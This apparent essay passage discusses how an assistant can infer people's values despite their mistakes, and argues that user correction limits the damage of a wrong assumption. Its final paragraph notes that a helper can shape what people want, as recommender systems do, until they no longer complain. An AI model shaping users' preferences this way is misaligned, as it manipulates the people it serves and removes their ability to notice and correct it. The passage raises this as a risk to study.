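Zhi-Xuan's group still needs an account of human error to understand the people the assistant serves. They recommend resource rationality, which they think may succeed where simplicity fails. Resource rationality gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, which is sensible in general but favours the dieter's plan over her choice at the party. The group describes its paper as a broad review and research agenda that doesn't try to argue decisively for any one of its claims.

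### Where a wrong assumption does the most damage

All of these approaches assume something about people's mistakes, so the result's practical importance depends on what happens when that assumption is wrong. In a narrow domain, people's goals are usually clear enough that they can agree on what a mistake is. A wrong turn is a mistake whether the driver values speed or scenery, unless she took it for the view. In a broad domain, deciding what is a mistake depends more on which wants count, and a slightly wrong account of one part of life can affect the account of all the others.

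The damage also grows with how far a system departs from what people already do. A program that copies the doctor will repeat her mistakes, but the hospital has dealt with those for years. A program that corrects her will do things no doctor has done, and if it misclassifies her good habits as errors, it will remove them. Using the system less aggressively reduces the risk. A program that only flags the ten doubtful scans for her to recheck can be wrong about all of them and do little harm.

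Correction can make even a bad assumption tolerable. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a helper has misread the dieter, and that this makes her worse off by 1 unit at each party. The expected loss is 0.6 if she notices and corrects it after two parties, but 30 if nobody notices for 100 parties. Correction also depends on a normative assumption, because the helper has to treat her complaint as a reason to change rather than as another bias. That assumption is much easier to accept than a full theory of her values, and almost everyone who designs such systems would want to make it.

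She must also be able to tell that something is wrong. If the helper has influenced what she wants, as a recommender system can, she may have no complaint. This risk is small for a program that plans one person's meals, but much more serious for a system that spends decades deciding how a country educates its children, because the adults who judge the results will have learned from that system what a good education is.
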